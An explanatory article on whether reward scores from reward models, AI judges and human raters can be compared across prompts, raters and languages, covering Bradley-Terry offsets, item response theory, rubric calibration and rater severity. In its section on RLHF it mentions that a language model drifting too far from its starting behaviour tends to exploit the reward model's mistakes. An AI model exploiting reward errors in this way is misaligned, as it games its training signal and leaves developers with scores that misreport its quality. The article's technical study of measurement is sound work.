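# Are reward scores comparable across prompts, raters and cultures?

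## What a reward score is and when two scores can be compared

A reward score is a number that rates the quality of an AI model's response to a prompt (the text a user enters). Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to evaluate the results. Some scores come from people who rate or compare responses. Others come from AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers, or from reward models, which learn from human judgments to assign a single quality score to any prompt and response. When two answers to the same prompt are scored, the higher score usually marks the better answer. Scores from different prompts, raters, languages or cultures are much harder to compare, because a 4 in one setting may represent the same quality as a 3 in another.

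### From human judgments to a score

InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022, set the pattern for much of the later work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rate single responses for overall quality from 1 to 7 and to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36), trained the reward model on the pairs, and used the ratings for evaluation. Contractors who supplied training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

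Some later projects also record how strong a preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators rate each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart.

In tests across 47 languages, *MENLO* (2025) reports that AI judges scored responses more reliably when they saw two side by side than when they rated one at a time, with gains of up to 18% in preference accuracy. However, a choice between two responses doesn't alone show whether both were good or both were bad.

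To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove its final output layer and add one that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. They then adjust the network until its numbers predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The link between numbers and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

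P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(score of a − score of b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. If z is the gap between two scores, equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behavior. The penalty is there because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Reward models can also be used to filter training data or to choose answers in "best-of-n" sampling, in which a system writes several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the top score (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Best-of-n only compares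 scores for the same prompt, but filtering a large data set usually requires comparing scores from different prompts.

### What a number can carry

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only order matters, so any transformation that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, differences matter too, so one can only multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + b), as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only the multiplication.

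The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. It also notes that on a 1-to-7 scale of agreement, there is no obvious reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Strictly speaking, averages of such ratings are therefore suspect. Stevens thought that averages of ordinal data go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that they often lead to fruitful results and banning them would serve no good purpose.

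Stevens's classes describe one scale at a time. Scores from two contexts can be compared only if the contexts also share a zero and a unit. The zero can be a convention, as it is in Celsius, where readings from two thermometers are still comparable. Comparing a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit reading requires the a and b that convert one scale to the other.

Training a reward model does not determine b, the constant that sets the zero point. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1. If we add 100 to both, the gap is still 1, so the predicted preference is still 73% and the model fits the raters' choices equally well. We could add a different constant for each prompt and the fit would still not change. Ouyang and colleagues knew that their training left the zero point open, so they shifted all scores to make the contractors' own written answers average 0. But applying the same shift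 to every prompt does not make scores comparable between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

The unit of a reward score is less arbitrary than its zero, because a gap of one point always means odds of 73 to 27 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. It may still not be the unit one wants, because those odds depend on how consistently raters choose as well as how far apart the two answers are. If raters are careless or unsure on a prompt, their choices move toward 50–50 and the fitted scores move closer together, even if the answers differ in quality as much as on other prompts.

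### Offset and spread

The offset, a, is a constant added to every score in one context, which moves the zero point. The spread, b, is the number of score points that correspond to a given real difference in quality in that context, so it sets the unit of measurement.

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same three answers and agree completely about their quality. One is weak, one middling and one strong, with equal steps between them. Ana and Ben differ only in how they use a 1-to-5 scale, and the table shows two ways Ben's scores might differ from Ana's.

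| | Weak answer | Middling answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben, with an offset of +1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben, with twice the spread | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With the offset, Ben gives the weak answer a 3, and Ana gives the middling answer a 3. If each had read only that answer, the two answers would look tied. Subtracting each rater's average fixes this, but only because both read the same three answers. If Ben had received better answers than Ana, his average should be higher, and subtracting it would erase a real difference.

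With the doubled spread, Ana and Ben have the same average, so subtracting each rater's average doesn't remove the difference between their scores. Ben puts four points between the weak and strong answers where Ana puts two, so his opinion about which answer is better counts twice as much as hers in any sum of their scores. A correlation would reveal neither problem, because Ana's scores correlate perfectly with Ben's in both rows.

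Ratings on real forms don't follow x′ = ax + b exactly, because the scale has limits. An offset of +2 would raise the strong answer to 6, but the form stops at 5. Ben would therefore give both the middling and the strong answer a 5, and no later arithmetic could recover the difference between them.

The HelpSteer3 data shows something like a difference in spread. Annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, marked the general, science and code prompts, and their marks clustered near −2 and +2. Annotators from another vendor, Translated, marked the multilingual prompts, and their marks clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give strong judgments. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations volunteered by users, and the responses to them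 may really have differed less. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their marks had the same two peaks as Scale AI's other marks. This slightly favors the vendor explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because code prompts may be harder for their own reasons, and the two groups of annotators never marked the same pairs.

### Scale use, meaning and real disagreement

Ana and Ben had the same opinions and understood the question in the same way, but raters can also interpret a question differently. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors had to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Toxic text does harm in a customer chatbot, but it could be useful to someone training a filter to detect it. Two contractors who shared the same values and used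 the scale in the same way could still answer differently if they imagined different uses. The replacement questions were narrower, such as whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant or denigrated a protected class.

A question's meaning can also change within a single team's work. When labeling InstructGPT's training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims, but their instructions for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. "Better" therefore meant somewhat different things in the two sets of judgments, and no choice of a and b converts one into the other. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, look for this problem with tests for differential item functioning.

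Scores can also differ because raters want different things. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one, even if both understand "helpful" and use the scale in the same way. The difference in their scores then reflects their preferences, and a correction that removed it would discard that information.

In principle, differences in scale use, interpretation and opinion produce different patterns in the scores. Raters who differ only in how they use the scale still rank the responses in the same order. If they interpret the question differently, their rankings can differ too, but the difference should shrink when the question is worded more clearly. Disagreement about the responses remains even with clearer wording. In practice, these causes can be hard to tell apart. The difficult case seems to be a rater who gives low scores to everything on some topic. This looks like an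 offset in scale use, but the rater may sincerely think all the answers are bad.

How a judge uses a scale can also be hard to separate from what its scores mean. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then converted the scores to a common range. If a judge only rescaled the same underlying score each time, the converted scores should match almost perfectly. They nearly did on fairly objective tasks such as spotting toxic text, but they matched much less well on open-ended quality, especially for the weaker judges. The team suggests that a new scale can change how a judge applies the grading instructions as well as where its scores fall.

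### Two formulas with one form

Item response theory (IRT), which grew up around educational testing, places the things measured and the questions asked about them on one scale. Its basic two-parameter formula gives the chance of a "yes", or of a correct answer:

P(yes) = sigmoid(discrimination × (level − difficulty))

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) applies the idea to AI responses that a judge checks against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The level is the quality of the response. The difficulty of a criterion is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it. Discrimination measures how sharply that chance rises around that point. For a response one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 88% if it is 2. If every criterion has a discrimination of 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

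This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second response, plus a multiplier. Both formulas apply the same curve to a difference, so neither determines where zero is on its scale. For example, adding 5 to every level and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged.

Whether scores can be compared depends on how many zero points the data leave undetermined. If two groups answer the same questions, one group's levels can't be shifted alone, because that would require shifting the questions' difficulties, which also affect the other group's answers. One free constant remains for the whole data set, and any convention will fix it. In ordinary preference data, raters never compare an answer about tax with an answer about poetry, so each prompt has its own free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that when the training data contain comparisons within each subject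 area but never between areas, a comparison of scores across areas "is not grounded". A reward model is a single network, and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others, so the offsets between prompts are unlikely to be random, but the raters' choices do nothing to correct them.

The IRT formula does not make scores comparable across prompts unless the prompts share criteria. Yazdani and colleagues use a separate list of criteria for each prompt, so the quality they estimate is specific to that list.

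*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what extra anchoring can do. It ranked 18 language models by combining right-or-wrong benchmark results with preferences derived from a reward model, then repeated the ranking with a different reward model. The two rankings correlated at 0.96 for coding and 0.99 for mathematics, but only 0.25 for everyday queries, which had no right-or-wrong results. The evidence is suggestive at best, since all 18 models answered the everyday queries too. Those queries lacked an objective standard, but they may also differ from coding problems in other ways.

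### Why ordinary tests miss a shift

Scores may not be comparable across prompts, raters or cultures. Scores for different prompts may have different offsets because nothing in the training data links them. Raters differ in severity, meaning that some give lower marks than others to work of the same quality. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term to IRT to account for this. People in different cultures, or AI judges reading different languages, may use the same scale differently or interpret the same question differently.

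The usual tests of reward models cannot detect this kind of shift because they check the order of scores within a prompt. In RewardBench 2, a reward model passes an item if it scores the correct response higher than three wrong ones to the same prompt. One part of the benchmark also checks the size of the gaps between scores, but still within a single prompt. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that right answers beat wrong ones by more than the right answers differ from each other. *RMGAP* (2026) also tests order, using accuracy on pairs, accuracy at picking the best of several responses, and the stability of rankings when the prompt is reworded.

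Testing whether a reward model ranks responses correctly also reveals little about how far apart its scores are. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared two reward models and found that the standard Bradley-Terry model sometimes scored the wrong response as much as 20 points above the right one, while the other model's errors never exceeded 2.5 points. Plain accuracy counts all these errors equally, whatever their size.

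Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, state that adding a prompt-specific constant to every score leaves comparisons within a prompt, best-of-n choices and pairwise accuracy unchanged, but can change which responses are selected from a pool covering many prompts. They also trained versions of a small reward model with and without each prompt's average human rating. The version trained without the averages ordered slightly more pairs correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version kept its top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses kept by the version without the averages had lower human ratings, by about 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Pairwise accuracy can also miss shifts between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that evaluators with pairwise accuracy above 90% still gave the same content different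 scores in different languages.

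## Scores for different prompts

A reward model can rank the answers to each prompt correctly and still score a bad answer to one prompt above a good answer to another. More comparisons between answers to the same prompt won't fix this, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a constant undetermined in each prompt's scores. Researchers have tried to determine it in three ways: comparing answers to different prompts, training on labels that judge each answer by itself, and checking every answer against the same list of criteria.

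### The constant that cancels

If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is the sigmoid of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Now make a second reward model, r′, by adding an amount c(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to one prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Under r′, the gap between the two responses is

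r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that training maximizes a likelihood that depends only on score differences within a prompt, so the constant cancels. The two models therefore fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well, however large the set.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 7 and 6. Both gaps are one point, so for each prompt the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Ranking all four responses by score puts both poems well above both tax answers. Subtracting 10 from each poem's score, giving −3 and −4, would put both poems below both tax answers without changing either probability.

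The training steps lead to the same conclusion. If the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, the next step raises that response's score in proportion to the remaining 0.27 and lowers the other response's score by the same amount. If every response had its own freely adjustable score, the average score on a prompt would never change.

Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models, uses the same formula but avoids this problem. It scores whole language models and compares them with one another on many prompts, so only one constant remains free for the entire ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes for Chatbot Arena, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward model training, by contrast, a typical response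 appears in only one comparison, against another response to the same prompt.

### What sets the constant in practice

When the scores are just a list of numbers, statisticians choose the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to sum to zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks AI agents' attempts at software tasks, fits separate scores for each task and re-centers them after every step of the fit. The average score for each task is therefore the same whether the agents did well or badly. This is harmless in that paper because the later reward calculation uses only relative values, but comparing the scores across tasks would be misleading.

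A neural reward model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the text, and computes the score from that. Some features of the embedding describe the response, such as whether it contains an error. The network can learn from tax questions that errors lower the score and apply this to other topics, which makes its scores somewhat comparable across prompts. Other features describe only the prompt, such as its topic, and are much the same for both responses in a pair. If the network adds five points to every response about poetry, the difference between the two scores stays the same, so training doesn't penalize the bonus. The size of any such bonus depends on the network's starting weights and on side effects of what it learned elsewhere.

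Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, then with enough comparisons a suitable network's scores converge to the true reward "up to an additive constant". Their error bound is an average over pairs chosen in the same way as the training pairs. If each training pair contains two responses to the same prompt, the bound limits errors in score differences within prompts, but c(x) can still vary between prompts. Their setup also allows pairs from different prompts, and including such pairs in the training data would extend the bound to score differences between prompts.

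Developers sometimes center rewards explicitly, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as subtracting a running mean. The mean of the example scores is 4, so centering turns 2, 1, 7 and 6 into −2, −3, 3 and 2, and the poems are still five points ahead. A stronger method would penalize the model whenever a pair's average score differs from zero. At full strength, this penalty would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The scores would look comparable, but only because the penalty treats the answers to every prompt as equally good on average. If both tax answers were excellent and both poems were bad, the penalty would erase that difference in quality. Some training methods rely on a similar convention when they normalize rewards within each prompt's group of responses.

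The free constant matters most when someone reads a score by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a single Bradley-Terry score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". Uses such as blocking unsafe answers therefore need an extra step to convert scores into probabilities, according to the paper. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the same criticism of acceptance thresholds. A rule that keeps every answer above 5 would keep both poems and reject both tax answers, although the raters gave no reason to treat them differently.

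### Why the unit changes too

Correcting the constant for each prompt would still leave the unit uncorrected, because the unit depends on how consistently raters choose. Sun and colleagues write the chance that a rater picks the better of two responses as

P(correct choice) = sigmoid(β × real gap in quality)

where β measures how reliably the rater detects a difference. Suppose the real gap is 1 on two prompts. On the first, raters find the answers hard to judge and β is 0.5, so they choose correctly 62% of the time. On the second, β is 3 and they choose correctly 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices will show a gap of half a point on the first prompt and three points on the second. Nothing in the choices themselves separates a small difference that raters see clearly from a large one that they see poorly.

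*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who have limited attention and fall back on default preferences, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. It finds that many combinations of real reward, attention and defaults are "observationally equivalent", meaning that they produce the same choices. If the defaults are strong enough, the fitted scores can reverse the order that careful raters would give.

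One can test whether a set of choices fits a single scale. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, A should beat C by two, and the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if the differences add up this way in every loop of comparisons. But the test can't tell whether the score measures quality, since choices based on a consistent preference for short answers would also pass.

### A test that crosses prompts

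Testing whether scores are comparable across prompts requires comparing good and bad answers from the whole collection. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC, or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In the running example, suppose the higher-scoring answer to each prompt is good and the other is bad. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUC compares every good answer with every bad one, including answers to different prompts, which gives four pairs. The good poem (7) scores higher than the bad poem (6) and the bad tax answer (1). The good tax answer (2) scores higher than the bad tax answer but lower than the bad poem. Three of the four pairs are ordered correctly, so the AUC is 0.75.

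An AUC doesn't test this if the scores are first rescaled separately for each prompt. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 32 responses to each benchmark prompt, checked automatically which were correct, and calculated how well reward models separated the correct ones from the rest. Before calculating the AUC, they rescaled each prompt's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. In the example, both pairs would become 1 and 0, and the AUC would rise from 0.75 to 1, because the rescaling removes the differences in offset and spread that a test across prompts needs to detect.

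### Comparing answers to different questions

The most direct remedy is to ask raters to compare responses to different prompts. If a rater compares a tax answer with a poem, c(tax) and c(poem) no longer cancel, so the choice gives information about the difference between them. Raters don't need to compare responses to every pair of prompts directly, because a chain of comparisons can link two prompts.

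Sun and colleagues tried pairing responses to different prompts, though their aim was to reduce labeling mistakes. Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes raters more likely to mislabel them. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, because some prompts draw better answers than others. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, pairing responses from different prompts raises the average share of correct labels.

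Under their formulas, raters label about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly if response quality on a prompt follows a normal distribution with variance σ² and β²σ² equals 1. If average quality also varies across prompts, with the same variance σ², pairing responses from different prompts doubles the variance of the quality gap between them and raises accuracy to about 72.5%.

This calculation assumes that raters are as reliable when comparing answers to different prompts as when comparing answers to the same prompt, which is doubtful for human raters. They can compare two answers to one tax question point by point, but a tax answer and a poem have little in common to compare. In the example, a drop of about 30% in β would cancel the gain.

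The experiments can't settle this because no people took part. The raters were reward models trained earlier, which the team treats as the "golden" standard, with random errors added. The team drew prompts from two Anthropic data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and generated responses with three open language models and a fine-tuned version of each. In the main comparison, the team trained reward models on 40,000 labeled pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to two prompts chosen at random. They then used the new reward model for best-of-n sampling, with 500 responses to each test prompt, and measured how much the score from the golden model improved.

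Training on pairs of responses to different prompts gave better results overall. The team then varied the quality gap between same-prompt responses. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, reward models trained on same-prompt pairs often learned nothing useful, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When they paired the best response with the worst, switching made little difference. This supports their explanation that larger gaps produce better labels. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may well have the same weakness.

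But picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt uses only the order within that prompt. The experiments show that cross-prompt comparisons can make a reward model better at ranking responses to the same prompt, but they don't show whether its scores became comparable across prompts. If the golden model was itself trained on same-prompt comparisons, its scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and the new reward model would learn those offsets as if they were differences in quality.

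Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler reward model, a classifier that looks at one response and predicts whether it won its comparison. It generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier predicts a probability for each response separately, but this does not solve the problem of the free constant when it is trained on same-prompt pairs. Each of those comparisons has one winner and one loser, so the average label is 50% on every prompt, however good or bad the answers are. Only cross-prompt pairs allow the responses to one prompt to win more often than the responses to another.

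Human raters would also need to know what "better" means when the answers respond to different prompts. A flawless answer to "What is the capital of France?" does everything its user asked, but a decent, incomplete explanation of a cancer treatment may be far more valuable to its reader. A rater could reasonably choose either, and the two readings of "better" lead to different values of c(x). The simulated raters never faced this choice, because a reward model returns a number for any text. A developer who wants to discard poor training examples probably wants raters to judge how well each answer does what its user asked, while one who is deciding which answers deserve an expert's time may want them to judge how valuable each answer is to its reader. If the instructions don't specify a reading, the fitted constants will reflect whatever mixture of readings the raters used.

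A milder version compares only responses to similar questions, where "better" is easier to interpret. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier training method, RPO, that compares responses to identical and similar prompts and weights the comparisons by similarity. Comparisons between neighboring topics could in principle form chains across a whole data set, although errors would build up along a long chain.

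### Labels for single answers

A second approach trains on labels for individual answers instead of comparisons between answers. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives its labels from what users wrote after each response in WildChat, a large public collection of chats between people and language models. For example, "Perfect answer" indicates satisfaction, and "I asked for Python, not C++" indicates a mistake.

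In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted a larger set of messages into five levels. The team then moved some of the neutral messages into the positive levels and dropped the rest. That left about 186,000 responses, labeled 1 (outright rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction).

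The reward model learns to predict whether a label exceeds each of the three boundaries between the levels. For a response with label 3, the loss is

loss = −log P(label > 1) − log P(label > 2) − log(1 − P(label > 3))

so the model does well if it gives the first two events a high probability and the third a low one. Its score is the label it expects on average:

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

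If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This loss has no free constant for each prompt. Raising the scores of all poems would mean raising their predicted probabilities, which would increase the loss for every poem that a user rejected. The loss doesn't require the four levels to be equally far apart, but the score treats them as if they were, because it gives each boundary the same weight.

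Peng and colleagues tested comparability directly. They took responses from conversations held out of training and labeled each positive or negative. Two team members checked the negative cases and removed those that seemed to reflect personal taste more than a poor response. On the remaining 948 cases, WildReward had a significantly higher ROC-AUC than several conventional reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The test pools all the conversations without rescaling, so it measures whether good responses outrank bad ones across prompts.

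The result fits the theory, but the comparison gave WildReward an advantage. Its training labels came from the same collection of chats as the test labels and were produced by nearly the same procedure. The other reward models were trained on different people's preferences, so they might have done worse even if their scores had been comparable across prompts. Training a Bradley-Terry model on pairs from the same conversations would separate the two explanations.

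WildReward's better AUC doesn't come from being better at ordering pairs in general. The larger of its two versions scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking responses to the same prompt, below seven of the eight conventional models compared. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, where the best conventional model scored 62.8%.

Labels for single answers can also carry offsets. Users often react angrily when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so correct responses to such prompts get low labels. Peng and colleagues found and fixed only about 572 of these cases. When they trained the smaller version of WildReward without the fix, its accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless prompts that deserved a helpful answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, which suggests that the model had become biased against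 refusing.

Other topics might have similar offsets that are harder to spot. A programmer who runs faulty code finds out quickly and complains, while someone who receives wrong historical facts may never notice. If so, code would get lower labels than history for equally good answers. The labels can also reflect the judgment of the language model that assigned them. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to judge the response itself, and to label it positive if it was good or a rejection if it was poor. Those labels are comparable across topics only to the extent that the model applies the same standard to each.

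*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines the two kinds of data. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and it learns from ordinary pairs that the preferred response should probably get the higher rating. Some pairs also label each response "good", "normal" or "bad", which pushes the predicted ratings into the matching part of the scale. Two good answers can then both score high while one still scores higher than the other. Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size. Those benchmarks mainly test the order of responses to the same prompt, so the change should be small if the labels mostly affect the zero point.

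### One rubric for every query

The third approach keeps the fine distinctions that comparisons make and uses a shared list of criteria to place them on one scale. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) developed it for search engines at the AI company Cohere and describe it in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Their system scores how relevant a document is to a search query, so the query corresponds to the prompt and the document to the response.

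The method works in two stages. In the first, an AI judge reads ten documents at a time and scores their relevance from −5 to 5. The method discards the level of these scores and turns the differences between documents into preferences. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the preferences gives each document a score that is meaningful only within its query. In the second stage, the judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The questions are the same for every query and become progressively more demanding.

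| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Is the topic clearly related to the query? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing or detail in the query? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Does it answer the main question directly? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

Item response theory then connects the stages:

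P(yes) = sigmoid(discrimination × (τ × Bradley-Terry score + α − difficulty))

The expression τ × score + α converts a document's score within its query into a relevance level on the common scale. Each query has its own offset α and scale factor τ, which corrects the spread of its scores. The difficulties and discriminations are the same for all queries.

The answers determine α and τ. For a hypothetical query, documents with a Bradley-Terry score of −1 pass the "useful information" criterion half the time, and documents with a score of 1 pass the "direct answer" criterion half the time. A score of −1 then corresponds to the first criterion's difficulty, −2.00, and a score of 1 to the second's, 0.71. A difference of 2 on the old scale equals 2.71 on the new one, so τ is about 1.36, and α must be about −0.65 for both scores to match. In practice the method uses all the answers at once and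 fits the criteria's difficulties and discriminations together with the queries' offsets and scale factors.

The conversion multiplies the Bradley-Terry scores of all documents for a query by the same positive τ and adds the same α, so it can't change their order. Any improvement from calibration must therefore come from comparisons between queries.

The fitted scale factor τ ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. One Bradley-Terry point could therefore represent about three times as much relevance on one query as on another. Shifting only the zero points would not have corrected this difference in spread.

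To check the results against human judgment, the team hired 46 contractors, who gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. The rank correlation between each query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after. For individual documents pooled across all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the collection.

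The uncalibrated scores correlated with the grades despite their arbitrary zero points, probably because each query came with about 150 candidate documents, most of them irrelevant. A zero point near the average of such a pool represents a similarly low level of relevance on most queries, which makes scores roughly comparable across queries. A handful of chatbot responses to each prompt would not make scores comparable in this way.

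The study's design may explain part of the agreement with people. The contractors were asked whether a document was on topic, useful, a direct answer and complete, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that these questions resemble the rubric. Scores based on the share of criteria that a document passed distinguished between competing search systems about as often as the full method did. The scale thus seems to come mostly from the rubric, while the comparisons separate documents that pass the same criteria.

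Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could also calibrate chatbot comparisons, but they tested only the relevance of documents. Chat would first require criteria that make sense for every prompt and are equally hard to meet on all of them. This held reasonably well in search, where each criterion's difficulty and discrimination, fitted on the other data sets, predicted the judge's answers on a new one much better than the criterion's overall pass rate did. Chat prompts vary more. "Does it answer the main question directly?" suits a tax question but hardly applies to a poem, and a vaguer criterion such as "Does it do what the user asked?" may be easy to meet on one prompt and hard on another. In the calibration, a change in the criterion's difficulty would then look like a change in the quality of the answers.

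A chat response can also be accurate but unsafe, or kind but wrong, and a single level can't represent both qualities. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version with separate levels for qualities such as correctness and safety, each with its own criteria. That would make scores for each quality comparable, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh safety against correctness. Their judge also assessed how relevant a document appeared, not whether it was true, and this omission matters more for a chatbot's answers than for search results.

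Prompts may also supply too little data for this method. Each search query had about 150 documents judged on five criteria, so around 750 distinct judgments helped determine its offset and scale factor. A prompt with four responses judged on the same criteria would supply only 20. The estimates would then depend heavily on the method's starting assumptions about typical offsets and scale factors, so prompts with unusual offsets, which need the most correction, would get too little.

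## Raters who are stricter, more lenient or more cautious

Two raters can agree about a response's quality and still give it different scores. Psychometricians call lasting differences of this kind rater effects. Specialists generally consider severity, the opposite of leniency, the most pervasive and damaging one, according to Eckes and Jin (2021). A severe rater's scores are shifted down relative to a lenient rater's. Raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores. One who shows centrality stays near the middle, perhaps giving only 3s, 4s and 5s on a 7-point scale, while one who shows extremity favors the ends.

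Rater effects may be a bigger problem in AI than in education. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that large testing companies use big pools of trained raters, many of whom score essays as a career, and that some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI developers often recruit from crowdsourcing sites or hire experts for short projects. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can noticeably change the results.

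Developers usually check raters by measuring how well they agree with each other, but Niu, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that agreement statistics can't detect differences in severity. Two equally harsh raters can agree perfectly, and a constant gap between two raters doesn't affect their correlation. The share of exact matches does fall when one rater is stricter, but it also falls when raters are careless, so a low share doesn't show which is the cause.

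### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, estimates severity and quality together. It describes a rater's choice between two neighboring scores, k and k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, that the rater gives the higher score instead of the lower one. Each response has its own quality, each question on the form has its own difficulty, and each rater has their own severity. Questions can differ in difficulty because it may be harder to score well on "factual accuracy" than on "coherence". Each step between scores also has its own threshold, so the step from 3 to 4 can be harder than the step from 2 to 3.

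Suppose a response's quality exceeds the question's difficulty by one logit and the threshold is zero. For a neutral rater, whose severity is zero, the right side equals 1, so if the rater gives one of the two scores, the chance that it is the higher one is sigmoid(1), or 0.73. For a rater one logit more severe, the right side equals 0 and the chance falls to 0.50.

A 3-point scale has two such steps. The table shows the model's predictions for the same response, with thresholds of −1 and +1 for every rater except the third. The third rater is as severe as the first but has thresholds of −3 and +3, which make it easy to get above the bottom score and hard to reach the top one.

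| | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rater | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.4 |
| Rater one logit more severe | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Rater who prefers the middle | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.1 |

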